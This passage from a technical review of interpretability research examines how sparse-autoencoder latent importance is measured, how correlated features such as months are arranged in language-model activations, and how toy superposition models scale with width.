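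In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 latents with the largest effects had no match in an SAE trained from a different random initialization. Delisle and Tan corrected the ranking by excluding every latent whose squared overlap with the dominant direction was 0.01 or more, which removed less than 4% of the live latents. The table shows the mean effect of the top 50 latents before and after this correction, and the share of them that reappeared in other runs.

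| Model | Layer (from 0) | Latents | Mean effect of top 50 (nats) | After correction | Top 50 that reappear | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 3,072 | 0.097 | 0.013 | 5.5% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12 | 8,192 | 0.054 | 0.006 | 6% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 16,384 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14 | 14,336 | 0.110 | 0.018 | 6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 9,216 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 87% | 96% |
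| Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 14,336 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 92% | 92% |

Without the correction, the top of GPT-2's importance curve would be about seven times too high, while Gemma-2-9B's would hardly change. Comparing uncorrected curves between models would therefore mostly show how dominant this one direction is in each. The latents that together reconstruct this direction make up about 1% of the live latents, but their share of the summed ablation effects is 2 to 66 times their share of the dictionary.

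These averages depend on p, how often a latent fires. In the GPT-2 dictionary, an average of 64 of the 3,072 latents fire on each token, so the average latent fires on 2.1% of tokens. If the corrected top 50 fire that often and affect only the tokens they fire on, an average effect of 0.013 nats corresponds to about 0.6 nats per firing, enough to nearly halve the probability of the correct token. If they fire more often than average, the effect per firing is smaller.

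The ranking also depends on what replaces the latent's value. When Delisle and Tan zeroed latents in GPT-2, only 5.5% of the top 50 reappeared in other runs. When they instead replaced each positive value with another positive value of the same latent and left the zeros alone, 83% did. The second method keeps the feature present, so it tests whether the feature's exact strength matters, not whether its presence does. Zeroing the latent or filling in its mean better matches the toy model, which either stores a feature or drops it.

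### What gradients and reconstruction miss

Gradients take much less compute than ablations, but in the toy model they can miss a feature's importance completely. When the network reconstructs a feature perfectly, the loss Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Attribution would then assign the feature no importance, although removing it would raise the loss by Iᵢxᵢ². Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as the latent's value rises from zero to its actual level, would give the correct importance here.

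In real models, gradients predict the direction of an ablation's effect well. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested these predictions on four pairs of a model and an SAE, with models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They measured effects on the log-probability of the correct answer to prompts from eleven tasks. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the probability would rise or fall in 91 to 97% of cases. Linear probes, which use only the correlation between the latent and the answer, predicted the direction correctly in 17 to 35% of cases.

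The ranking is harder to get right than the sign. Delisle and Tan also ranked latents by the absolute value of gradient times activation. In Gemma-2-9B, only 16% of the top 50 latents on this measure reappeared in other runs, compared with 92% of the top 50 by ablation. The two measures must therefore select largely different latents, even in a model where the dominant direction causes few problems.

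Reconstruction is an even weaker guide, because a large part of an activation can have little effect on the output. Guo and colleagues give an example, chosen for illustration, in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the 23rd-ranked latent raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although it changed the activation only a quarter as much. Measured by its effect on the output, the 23rd-ranked latent has negative importance for this prompt, since the model predicts better without it. The toy model has no such features, because its importances are all positive.

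The dominant direction also distorts reconstruction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside that direction. Ranking latents by how much variance they explain would therefore give nearly all the importance to a single direction.

### Do frequent latents matter more?

If the effect per firing were unrelated to a latent's firing frequency p, the average effect would rise in proportion to p, and frequent latents would matter more only because they fire more often. For the toy model, it is more useful to know whether frequent latents also have a larger effect per firing.

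Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, measured the effect when active in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B as the change in the next-token distribution. Dividing this effect by the size of the intervention can reverse the result of a comparison on the same data. This is an example of the scale ambiguity, because dividing by size amounts to choosing a scale for the feature's values. Anyone comparing frequent and rare latents would also have to choose a scale.

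A latent's effect when active varies from token to token. Researchers usually measure it where the latent fires most strongly, but that token can differ between SAEs. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, each with one change in the training settings, so that their latents could be compared one to one. In Gemma-2-2B, any two of the SAEs had the same strongest token for only 13.9% of latents. Differences between SAEs in how much particular latents mattered accounted for 7.6% of the variance in measured effects, but for about zero when all six were measured on the same tokens. An estimate for the toy model should average over a random sample of firings, because the strongest firing may not be typical.

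Sun and colleagues found that many dense latents, meaning those that activate frequently, have little direct effect on the model's output. The matrix that turns Gemma-2-2B's final activations into token scores gives almost no weight to some directions, even though they account for a substantial part of the activations' size. Of the latents that lie largely in these directions, 75% are dense, and these make up 40% of the SAE's dense latents. Some of them still affect how uncertain the model's prediction is, so their total effect need not be small.

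*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) approaches the question indirectly by removing weights from a model and checking which latents survive, meaning that they still have a match in a new SAE. It divides latents into five groups by firing frequency. In 11 of 17 experimental conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. Instability across training runs would tend to produce the opposite pattern, since the latents that changed between runs in GPT-2 were mostly rare. But survival does not measure importance. The paper hypothesizes that frequent features rely on weights that many features share, which would make them easier to damage however much they matter.

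### Interactions between latents

Cancellation makes single ablations overstate a latent's importance, but redundancy makes them understate it. If either of two latents is enough for a prediction, removing only one has no effect, so both seem unimportant until someone removes them together. Later layers can also compensate by recovering the same information from other latents or from earlier tokens.

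*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports partial redundancy of this kind in GPT-2. The task is to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. Ten latents in layer 9 each respond to a particular recipient's name. Removing one latent lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 0.67 logits on average in sentences with the name it responds to, and had almost no effect on other sentences. Yet the ten latents together were not necessary for the task, and the paper attributes this to other pathways in the network that carry the same information.

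The amount of redundancy found also depends on the SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studies latents that each correspond to one vocabulary token, across 208 layers in seven combinations of model and SAE. Removing such a latent usually did more harm than removing a random latent of similar strength. This held even among the weakest quarter of latents, where the reported effect sizes imply that removing the single-token latent did more harm in roughly 64 to 72% of random comparisons. But in the Llama Scope SAEs, unlike the others, ablation left the prediction of the token largely intact, which suggests that a feature's measured importance depends partly on the SAE.

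Adding up the effects of removing latents one at a time can't correct for interactions between them. In GPT-2, the separate effects of Delisle and Tan's uncorrected top 50 latents add up to 4.83 nats, but removing a group of 455 latents along the dominant direction, which probably includes most of those 50, raised the loss by only 2.39 nats. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the separate effects of the top 50 add up to 5.50 nats, and removing all 50 together raised the loss by 5.65 nats. These two totals are close by coincidence, because the separate effects came almost entirely from broken cancellation, while most of the joint effect came from losing the dominant direction itself.

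### Comparing models of different sizes

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that researchers could estimate importance without ablation. If a network stores features in order of how much they reduce the loss, a larger model should store every feature a smaller one does, plus some less important ones. The fall in loss from one size to the next would then measure the combined importance of the added features. Varying a penalty on activations could serve the same purpose within one model size, because raising the penalty in the toy model removes features below a certain importance.

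Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed a version of this idea. They assume that a model learns discrete skills, called quanta, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The k-th most frequent skill helps on a share of tokens

pₖ ∝ k^−(1+α)

and every skill reduces the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps. A model that has learned the first n skills then has a loss above the minimum proportional to n^−α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls with model size at the same rate. A measured scaling law would therefore reveal the frequency curve.

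Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. A power law fit to the first six models gave a scaling exponent of α = 0.083, from which the quantization model predicts that skill frequencies fall with rank as a power law with exponent 1.083. The quantization model also assumes that every skill is equally important each time it is used, so each skill's contribution to the average loss follows the same curve.

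The loss on individual tokens only partly supports the idea. If each token depended on a single skill, its loss would drop suddenly at one model size. Michaud and colleagues found such tokens, but on most tokens the loss improved at several sizes. This could mean that most predictions rely on several skills, or that models improve gradually and there are no discrete skills. With only one training run per size, some sudden drops may also be noise.

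To find the skills, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by their gradients, which describe how the loss on each token would change if the model's weights changed. Tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the network. They used 10,000 tokens that the smallest model already predicted with high confidence. Many of the groups were coherent. When the groups were ranked by size, their sizes between ranks 100 and 1,000 fell as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this result is compatible with an exponent of 1.083.

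That uncertainty is too large to tell how much the rare skills matter in total. Skills beyond the millionth account for about 30% of the total contribution to the loss if the exponent is 1.083, but about 3% if it is 1.24. The choice of tokens also works against the original purpose, because a skill that only larger models learn can't appear among tokens that the smallest model predicts well.

The later analysis of SAE scaling in which one feature can take up several latents uses the same kind of frequency curve, but it describes dictionaries and does not measure how much features matter to the language model. To complete the method proposed in 2022, researchers would have to match individual features across models of different sizes. If both models are well trained, a feature that is missing from one and present in the next would have a value between the two models' storage thresholds.

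### Inferring importance from capacity

Scherlis and colleagues offer a way to infer importance from a single model. At the optimum, a little more capacity is worth the same for every feature that shares dimensions, but the amount each one already has depends on its importance. In their quadratic model, rearranging the solution for a shared feature's capacity Cᵢ gives

vᵢ / λ = ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2) / (k − 1)

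where vᵢ is the feature's importance, k is the kurtosis, and λ is the importance at which a feature gets its own dimension. With a kurtosis of 100, which corresponds to a firing probability of 1%, a capacity of 0.5 implies an importance of 0.51λ and a capacity of 0.1 implies 0.12λ. For sparse features, capacity is thus nearly proportional to importance, except when it is very small. A feature with no capacity or a full dimension gives only a limit, because its importance could lie anywhere below or above the sharing band.

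This importance is a feature's average effect over all inputs, not its effect each time it fires. Scherlis and colleagues scale every feature to a variance of 1 over all inputs, so a rare feature takes large values when it fires. If a feature is active with probability p and adds an amount A to the target whenever it is active, its importance in their model is pA. Researchers who inferred importance from capacity would therefore still have to divide it by p to get the effect per firing.

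The general balance condition assumes only that more capacity never increases the loss and that the network can realise every allowed division of capacity. To infer importance from capacity, we also need to know how the benefit of capacity diminishes for each feature, which depends on the activation function and the task. Training must also have reached the optimum, and the formula above assumes that features are independent.

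Capacity is hard to measure because it depends on a feature's overlap with every other stored feature, including those the SAE has missed. Errors in the dictionary also affect the measurement. In the absorption example with four orthogonal features, the latent for the specific feature overlapped with the general one by 0.71, which would reduce its measured capacity from 1 to 0.67. Shi and colleagues also distinguish seven quantities that researchers call capacity, so an estimate of a different one can't simply replace Cᵢ.

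Most SAEs scale their decoder directions to unit length, which removes much of the information this method needs. If 32,768 unit directions point randomly in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, each has a capacity of about 0.07, whatever its importance. Researchers could restore the lengths by multiplying each direction by the standard deviation of its latent. The squared length then equals the variance the latent contributes, which in the quadratic model nearly equals importance when features are sparse.

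That would justify using reconstruction to measure importance, but only because the quadratic model's output weights are all fixed at 1. In a language model, later layers can amplify a short vector or ignore a long one. For example, Gemma-2-2B's output matrix nearly ignores some of the largest parts of the model's activations.

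## How correlated are features, and what does correlation change?

Most of the toy predictions assume that features fire independently, but features of text do not. A passage that mentions Christmas is more likely to mention December, while a token that is "Monday" cannot also be "Tuesday". Firing probabilities alone therefore don't show how often two overlapping features fire on the same input.

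### Correlation in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues included correlated and anticorrelated sets of features in their synthetic data. The features in a correlated set all fire on the same inputs, though with unrelated values, while only one feature in an anticorrelated set can fire at a time.

The networks gave correlated features orthogonal directions when there was enough room, and moved those directions close together when there was less. With even less room, two correlated features a and b merged into their principal component, (a + b)/√2, the direction along which the pair varies most, and the network lost the difference between them. Anticorrelated features tended to overlap instead, usually by pointing in opposite directions.

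The two-feature calculation can be extended to explain most of this. Suppose two equally important features each fire with probability p, and both fire on a share q of inputs. If the network stores them as opposites in one dimension, it makes errors only when both fire, and the expected loss is q/3. If it stores their sum, it returns half of the sum for each feature, and the expected loss is p/3 − q/4. Opposites are cheaper when

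q/p < 4/7

The ratio q/p is the probability that one feature fires given that the other does. It equals p for independent features, which gives the earlier threshold of 0.57. It is 0 for anticorrelated features, so storing them as opposites adds no loss.

When two features always fire together, the ratio of their joint firing rate to their individual firing rate p is 1. Storing their sum then gives a lower loss than storing them in opposite directions or dropping one, however rare they are. At p = 0.05, the loss is 0.0042 for the sum, 0.0160 for dropping one feature and 0.0167 for opposite directions. Sparsity favors superposition only if it also makes joint firing rare relative to p. Halving p only halves the collisions between these features, instead of quartering them as it would if they fired independently.

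With more dimensions, correlation also affects which features share a dimension. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions. The features often formed an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set. Features in the same set are then at right angles, so they don't interfere even though they always fire together. Opposite features interfere only when both sets are active. If each set is active independently with probability p = 0.05, placing two features from the same set opposite each other would make them interfere twenty times as often.

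In a larger network, the features within each correlated set were again nearly orthogonal to one another, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. If the same is true of language models, principal component analysis might find the features active in a narrow kind of text, but it would fail on text in general.

One toy model had to represent three pairs of correlated features in only two dimensions. When the features were sparse, their directions formed a hexagon, with the two members of each pair side by side. The features in a pair are always active together, so a positive overlap between their directions correctly increases both outputs, whereas a negative overlap would partly cancel them. As the features became denser, the directions in each pair gradually merged, until the solution was the same as principal component analysis.

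### Words as features with real correlations

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) took their features from real text, because experimenters can build any correlation they like into toy data. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a word's feature is 1 if the word occurs in them and 0 otherwise. They then trained the 2022 network on about 1.6 million samples, with every word equally important. The features are known exactly, as in a toy model, but their frequencies and correlations come from the articles.

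Before the ReLU, the network's output for word i is

‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

The sum over the other words is the interference. If words were independent, it would be noise, and the network could at best keep it small or clip it with the ReLU. When words are correlated, the interference can be useful, because the presence of related words is evidence that word i is present too. In the ideal case, the data vary in no more than m dimensions and the network can project onto them. The interference, measured relative to the average input, is then exactly (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)xᵢ. For example, a word whose direction has a squared length of 0.2 gets the remaining 0.8 of its output from other words.

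Real text fits this case only approximately. The remaining error can make the network output words that are absent from the input, and a ReLU with a negative bias suppresses many of these false positives. Prieto and colleagues find both mechanisms in the same network, even for the same word.

Projection also needs much smaller weights. Storing n features in separate directions of length 1 requires a total squared weight of about n, while a projection onto m dimensions, where m is the network's width, requires only m. For 10,000 words and a width of 800, the projection's total is 12.5 times smaller. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, should therefore favour solutions that use correlation. In these networks, words with related meanings formed clusters at a width of 200. The clusters faded at a width of 800 but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Such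 clusters are hard to explain if networks always minimise overlap.

### Linear and non-linear superposition

Prieto and colleagues say that a feature is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with others but a linear decoder can still recover it. If recovery requires a non-linear decoder, the feature is in non-linear superposition. To tell the two cases apart, they freeze the trained network, fit a new decoder without a ReLU, and compute R², the share of each feature's variance that this decoder recovers.

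Two independent features stored in opposite directions along one dimension are an example of non-linear superposition. Shi and colleagues show that a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variance of both features when they are sparse enough, while the best linear decoder recovers only half.

At a width of 800 and a threshold of R² = 0.5, Prieto and colleagues count the 522 most frequent words as being in linear superposition and another 4,073 in non-linear superposition. The other 5,405 words presumably fall below the threshold with either decoder.

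This split is weak evidence that correlation helps frequent words in particular. If two independent words are stored as opposites of equal length, the best linear decoder recovers a share v₁/(v₁ + v₂) of the first word's variance, where v₁ and v₂ are the two variances. If one word occurs in 10% of samples and the other in 1%, the shares are 90% and 10%, so the frequent word would pass the test and the rare one would fail even without correlation. Some of the 522 words may also have a dimension almost to themselves, since the network has 800 dimensions.

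A more direct test compares a word's output in context with its output when it is the only word in the input. This test shows that interference can help. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 on real samples but near zero alone. In 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. "Christmas" is frequent enough to have a larger weight of its own, but its output alone was only 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" supplied much of the rest. The negative bias that keeps the network from outputting "Christmas" for every passage about December also lowers the output when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context.

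### Months and Roman numerals

The twelve months are correlated in a cycle in this text. For example, January occurs with February and December more often than with August. In a network of width 1,000, the months' directions form a circle in calendar order when plotted along their two main components. A linear decoder recovers the months with an R² of 0.98, and no two of their directions are orthogonal, so the months are in linear superposition by the definition above.

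The circle is only part of how the network stores the months. A linear decoder could not recover twelve words this accurately from a single plane unless two numbers almost fully determined which of them occurred, so the months must also differ in other dimensions. Prieto and colleagues find further structure in a third dimension.

The circle disappears when the network is wide enough. Prieto and colleagues tracked the overlaps within two groups of words, the months and the first ten Roman numerals, as they increased the width. In narrow networks, both groups had an ordered arrangement. As width increased, the months became nearly orthogonal first, while the rarer numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. This agrees with the toy models' prediction that, among equally important features, the more frequent ones get their own dimensions first, unless they are so frequent that a bias can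 replace them.

A synthetic dataset with twelve features, one for each month, shows how the arrangement of features changes as the network gets more dimensions. Each sample is generated by choosing a point in the year and making nearby months likely to occur. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the months in a circle, as a linear network does. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it stored them in pairs pointing in opposite directions and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12 dimensions, each month had its own dimension.

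The results depend on how much text each sample covers. With longer passages, more words were active per sample, fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output. Each activation in a language model belongs to a single token but carries information about the preceding text, so it isn't clear which passage length gives the most realistic correlations. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a month circle in a small transformer, but they trained it to list the words that had occurred so far, not to predict the next one.

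### One circular feature or twelve separate ones?

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had already found circles of months and weekdays in language models, but they interpreted them differently, treating each circle as a single two-dimensional feature.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" calls a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might count as independent parts, and dog breeds as parts that are never active together. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so the paper uses two scores to measure how close a set of points comes to each kind of split.

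To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and looked at the part of the activation that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 they found circles for weekdays, twentieth-century years and months, which ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a combination of the two scores. They also found circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles for days and months to calculate, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly and Mistral 7B answered 125, while both were right on about 60% of the 49 weekday questions. They replaced a day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.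 Mistral 7B also places "very early on Monday" nearer to Sunday than "very late on Monday", which suggests that the circle can represent times between the named days.

Prieto and colleagues respond that a circle need not be a multidimensional feature, because their network produces one from twelve separate words. The network does no calendar arithmetic, and its only information about the order of the months comes from their correlations. Engels and colleagues' own results for GPT-2 support this. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about what guessing would give, so skill at calendar arithmetic can't explain its circles.

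Correlation cannot explain every such shape, however. Prieto and colleagues trained one network on modular addition and another to predict the direction from one American city to another. No number or city appeared with some partners more often than with others, yet the first network learned circles and the second learned a map. Linear probes predicted the coordinates of cities they were not trained on with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions in the embeddings reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions reduced it to 22%. Prieto and colleagues call quantities such as these coordinates value-coding features, in contrast to presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is there.

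The two accounts are partly compatible, because correlation may create a circle that the model then learns to use for calculation. The interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B are good evidence that these models use the position on the circle in this task, but they provide little evidence about why the circle is there.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gradually moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B from the average for one day of the week towards the average for the next, and the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly. Moving between separate "Wednesday" and "Thursday" features could have the same effect, so this result doesn't show whether the model represents the days as separate features.

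If correlation causes models to represent the months in a circle, then shuffling which months occur together in the training text should break the circle, even if the text still contains the same calendar arithmetic. A second test is to vary the model's width. In wider models, a circle that comes from compression should fade as the months become orthogonal, while one needed for calculation should remain. Comparing existing models could give a first indication, but they also differ in training data and skill, so a clean test would require training models for the purpose.

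The number of features depends on whether the months in a language model are twelve separate features or values of one two-dimensional feature. Twelve features sharing a plane would mean six per dimension, while a single two-dimensional feature would occupy the plane without any superposition.

### Co-activation among SAE latents

Researchers again have to use latents to measure correlations in a language model. Bhalla and colleagues compared several measures on SAEs for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They took the three most relevant latents for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature) and checked whether each measure grouped the nine latents by concept.

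How often one latent fires when another does (the conditional firing probability) clearly separated the three groups, but the overlap between decoder directions and the ordinary correlation between the latents' values did not. At least for these latents, decoder directions are a poor substitute for co-activation data.

The other successful measure comes from the Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets. Each latent has a state sᵢ, which is +1 if it is active and −1 if not, and the probability of a combination of states is

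p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the dependence between latents i and j given the states of all the others. If two latents are correlated only because both tend to fire with a third, their coupling should be close to zero.

The sign of a coupling depends partly on how the SAE represents a concept, so it isn't a direct measure of correlation between features. If a small group of latents jointly spans a curved concept, such as the circle of weekdays, the latents fire together and their couplings are mostly positive. If each latent covers one part of the circle, they exclude one another and their couplings are negative. Bhalla and colleagues find that real SAEs mix these two arrangements, with many partly redundant latents for each concept. Among the latents for calendar years, for example, some respond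 to the last digit and fire on every tenth year, while others respond to the decade. A negative coupling can therefore mean that two properties of text rarely occur together, or only that the SAE has divided one property between two latents.

The same problem affects the opposite pairs among dense latents, which look like the toy model's arrangement of anticorrelated features. Sun and colleagues argue that such a pair represents a single signed quantity. If so, its two latents cannot both be active, by construction. Hedging also hides correlations by merging two correlated features into one latent.

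The TopK rule adds a problem specific to couplings. A zero coupling is guaranteed to mean conditional independence only if every combination of active and inactive latents is possible. With TopK and an L0 of 64, only combinations with exactly 64 active latents are possible. If 63 latents outside a pair are active, exactly one of the pair must be active, so no pair is independent given the rest, regardless of the language model's behavior. Bhalla and colleagues fitted their Llama couplings on a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes only the average number of active latents over a batch, so the problem should be milder there. JumpReLU SAEs would avoid a fixed count.

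Couplings also depend on the SAE's L0, the number of latents active on an input. In synthetic data with four curved shapes active at a time, the couplings grouped the latents most cleanly when L0 was about 8 to 16. At lower L0, individual latents represented several shapes, and at higher L0, the groups split into smaller ones.

Conditional firing probabilities are more robust to the TopK rule. In a dictionary of 32,768 equally frequent latents, fixing the number of active latents makes the average correlation between two latents only −1/32,767. Conditional firing probabilities are also easy to estimate in the range that matters most for sharing a dimension. If two latents each fire once in 100,000 tokens, each should fire about 100 times in a sample of 10 million tokens. At the 4/7 threshold for conditional firing probability, they should fire together about 57 times, while independent latents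 would almost never do so. Such a sample can't distinguish independence from mutual exclusion, but sharing a dimension adds little loss in either case.

Nine latents chosen for their known relationships don't show how correlated features typically are. To measure that, researchers would have to report conditional firing probabilities for pairs drawn from a whole dictionary. Preferably, they would also run the same test on synthetic data to see how much feature splitting and absorption distort those probabilities.

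### Which predictions survive correlation?

The prediction that rare features can share dimensions with little interference holds only for features that rarely fire together. Even if two features each fire only once in a million tokens, they may fire on the same tokens. Uneven frequencies already make the average firing probability less informative, and correlation reduces its usefulness further.

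Correlation doesn't change the mean number of active features, which is the sum of their firing probabilities, but it makes the number active on a given token more variable. If 200 features are active on average, the standard deviation is about 14 when features are rare and independent, and about 45 when they fire in groups of ten. Tokens with many active features then have more interference than you would predict from the average. This variation isn't visible in a TopK SAE, which gives every token the same L0.

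Toy models seem to predict the order in which features gain dimensions reasonably well. In the word network, frequent words were the easiest to recover, and the months became orthogonal before the Roman numerals. The boundary between stored and dropped features is less clear. Prieto and colleagues found that even words with an R² below 0.3 lay in clusters with related words. A network can thus give a word a sensible direction, based on the words it occurs with, while storing little about whether that word is present.

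The toy models' predictions of regular polytopes and minimal overlap are the least reliable when features are correlated. The best arrangement of correlated features can include large positive overlaps, so training does not always remove overlap. This also weakens the case for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's method of choosing L0 by minimising the overlap between latents, because a language model's true features may overlap more than the latents of the SAE that the method selects.

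Correlation does not change the storage bound of Garg and colleagues, because the bound requires accurate readings for every possible set of k active features, including sets that never occur in text. The bound may therefore overstate the width a model needs. If only some combinations occur, a network can allow interference in the others, so the width it needs depends on which combinations occur as well as on how many features are active.

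## Are real language models in the regime the toy models describe?

The polygons and phase diagrams published in 2022 mostly come from toy networks with a few dozen dimensions or fewer. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and earlier estimates suggest that between 25 and several hundred features are active on each token. Two later analyses study the same toy network when both its width and the number of features are large. They predict which features the network stores and how its loss falls with width, and these predictions can be compared with measurements on language models.

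### Weak and strong superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained the 2022 network with 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions and with 10,240 features in 8 to 1,024 dimensions. All features were equally important. In most experiments, the feature with rank i fired with probability proportional to 1/i^α, and one feature was active per input on average.

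In weak superposition, the network stores roughly the m most frequent features, nearly at right angles, and drops the rest. The loss then comes from the dropped features. Active features take values spread evenly between 0 and 2, so their mean square is 4/3 and the loss is about

L ≈ (4/3) Σᵢ>ₘ pᵢ

If α is above 1 and there are many more features than dimensions, this sum falls with the width m as m^−(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

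In strong superposition, the network stores all features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. Each active feature adds a loss roughly proportional to its squared overlaps with the others. For n directions of length 1, the average squared overlap is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

This is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. The loss should therefore halve when the width doubles, whatever the feature frequencies are. Liu and colleagues tested three frequency curves and found that in each case the loss fell as a power of the width. The exponent was 1.01 when frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when they followed a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 when they fell linearly.

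Very uneven frequencies change this. At most m(m + 1)/2 directions can all have the same small overlap with one another, which is about 2.7 million at a width of 2,304. In the trained networks, roughly the m²/2 most frequent features come close to such an arrangement, and the rest crowd together with larger overlaps. In the worst case, the crowded features contribute a loss proportional to their combined firing probability, which falls as m^−2(α−1). The fitted exponents follow a simple rule:

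exponent of the loss in width ≈ max{1, 2(α − 1)}

The two terms are equal at α = 1.5, so the skew of the frequencies affects the exponent only above that value. Liu and colleagues observed this rule in trained networks and can explain its two extremes, but did not derive it.

Ayonrinde, and separately Peter and Søgaard, fitted frequency curves to SAE latents and found exponents of about 1.0 to 1.2. If features have similar exponents, strong superposition predicts that the loss falls as 1/m, where m is the model's width, while weak superposition predicts that the loss falls with an exponent of at most 0.2. It should therefore be easy to tell the two regimes apart by how the loss changes with width, provided that the loss is limited by how well the model represents features.

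### The cost of storing one more feature

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, asked how wide the network has to be before it represents every feature. They mostly used 10,000 features, at first with equal firing probabilities. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though they were statistically identical, one with direction vectors of length near 1 and the other with lengths near zero. The first group grew with the width until it contained every feature, at what is called the critical width.

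To count the represented features, Guo and colleagues use

r = (Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖⁴

If k directions have the same length and the others have length zero, r equals k. Even below the critical width, r was always greater than m. A network that represents only some of the features can therefore still have strong superposition, whereas in the weak regime of Liu and colleagues the stored features hardly overlap.

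The critical width depends on the loss from dropping a feature and the loss from storing it. Dropping a feature with firing probability p adds about 4p/3 to the loss, however wide the network is. Storing it exposes it to crosstalk, the combined interference from all other active features. With Ē features active on average and a mean squared overlap of 1/m, the crosstalk has a variance of about (4/3)Ē/m.

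Crosstalk would do most of its damage on the many inputs where the feature is absent. The network prevents this with a negative bias, which lets the ReLU clip the crosstalk to zero. The rarer the features are, the more such inputs there are and the stronger the bias has to be. Its best size is about √(2 ln(n/Ē)) standard deviations of the crosstalk. But the bias also lowers the output when the feature is present. The network can compensate by lengthening the feature's direction, which corrects the average output but leaves weak activations too low and strong ones too high. This remaining error is the main cost of storing the feature:

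cost of storing ≈ (2p/3)(Ē/m) ln(n/Ē)

It equals the cost of dropping the feature when m is ½Ē ln(n/Ē). The critical width is twice that, because each additional feature also adds crosstalk to all the others:

m* ≈ Ē ln(n/Ē)

The 2022 paper's compressed-sensing bound has the same form, but it concerns whether features can be recovered at all, whereas the critical width is where storing every feature becomes worthwhile for a network that decodes with a single ReLU step. Because the toy network only has to keep its average error low, the critical width grows almost in proportion to the number of active features, rather than with nearly the square of that number as in Garg and colleagues' bound.

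When Guo and colleagues divided the width by Ē ln(n/Ē), the transitions in networks with different Ē lined up, which supports the formula's dependence on Ē. The constant in front is less certain. It is 1 for feature values spread evenly between 0 and 2, as here. For a network with 10,000 features and 50 active at once, the formula gives a critical width of 265, and the trained networks needed a width of at most 350 to represent every feature. The formula also implies that the critical width shrinks to zero as a feature's values become more alike, but in the experiments it grew. A more detailed numerical version of the theory does predict this growth. The constant therefore depends on how strongly features fire, which is poorly known for language models.

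The loss behaves differently above and below the critical width. According to the simplified formulas, doubling the width from 10% to 20% of the critical width reduces the loss by about 5%, while doubling it from the critical width halves the loss. Above the critical width, the loss also grows roughly with the square of Ē. Liu and colleagues found that the loss was proportional to Ē, but they tested only 1 to about 7.5 active features. Guo and colleagues derive the quadratic growth for much larger numbers of active features.

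### Unequal frequencies

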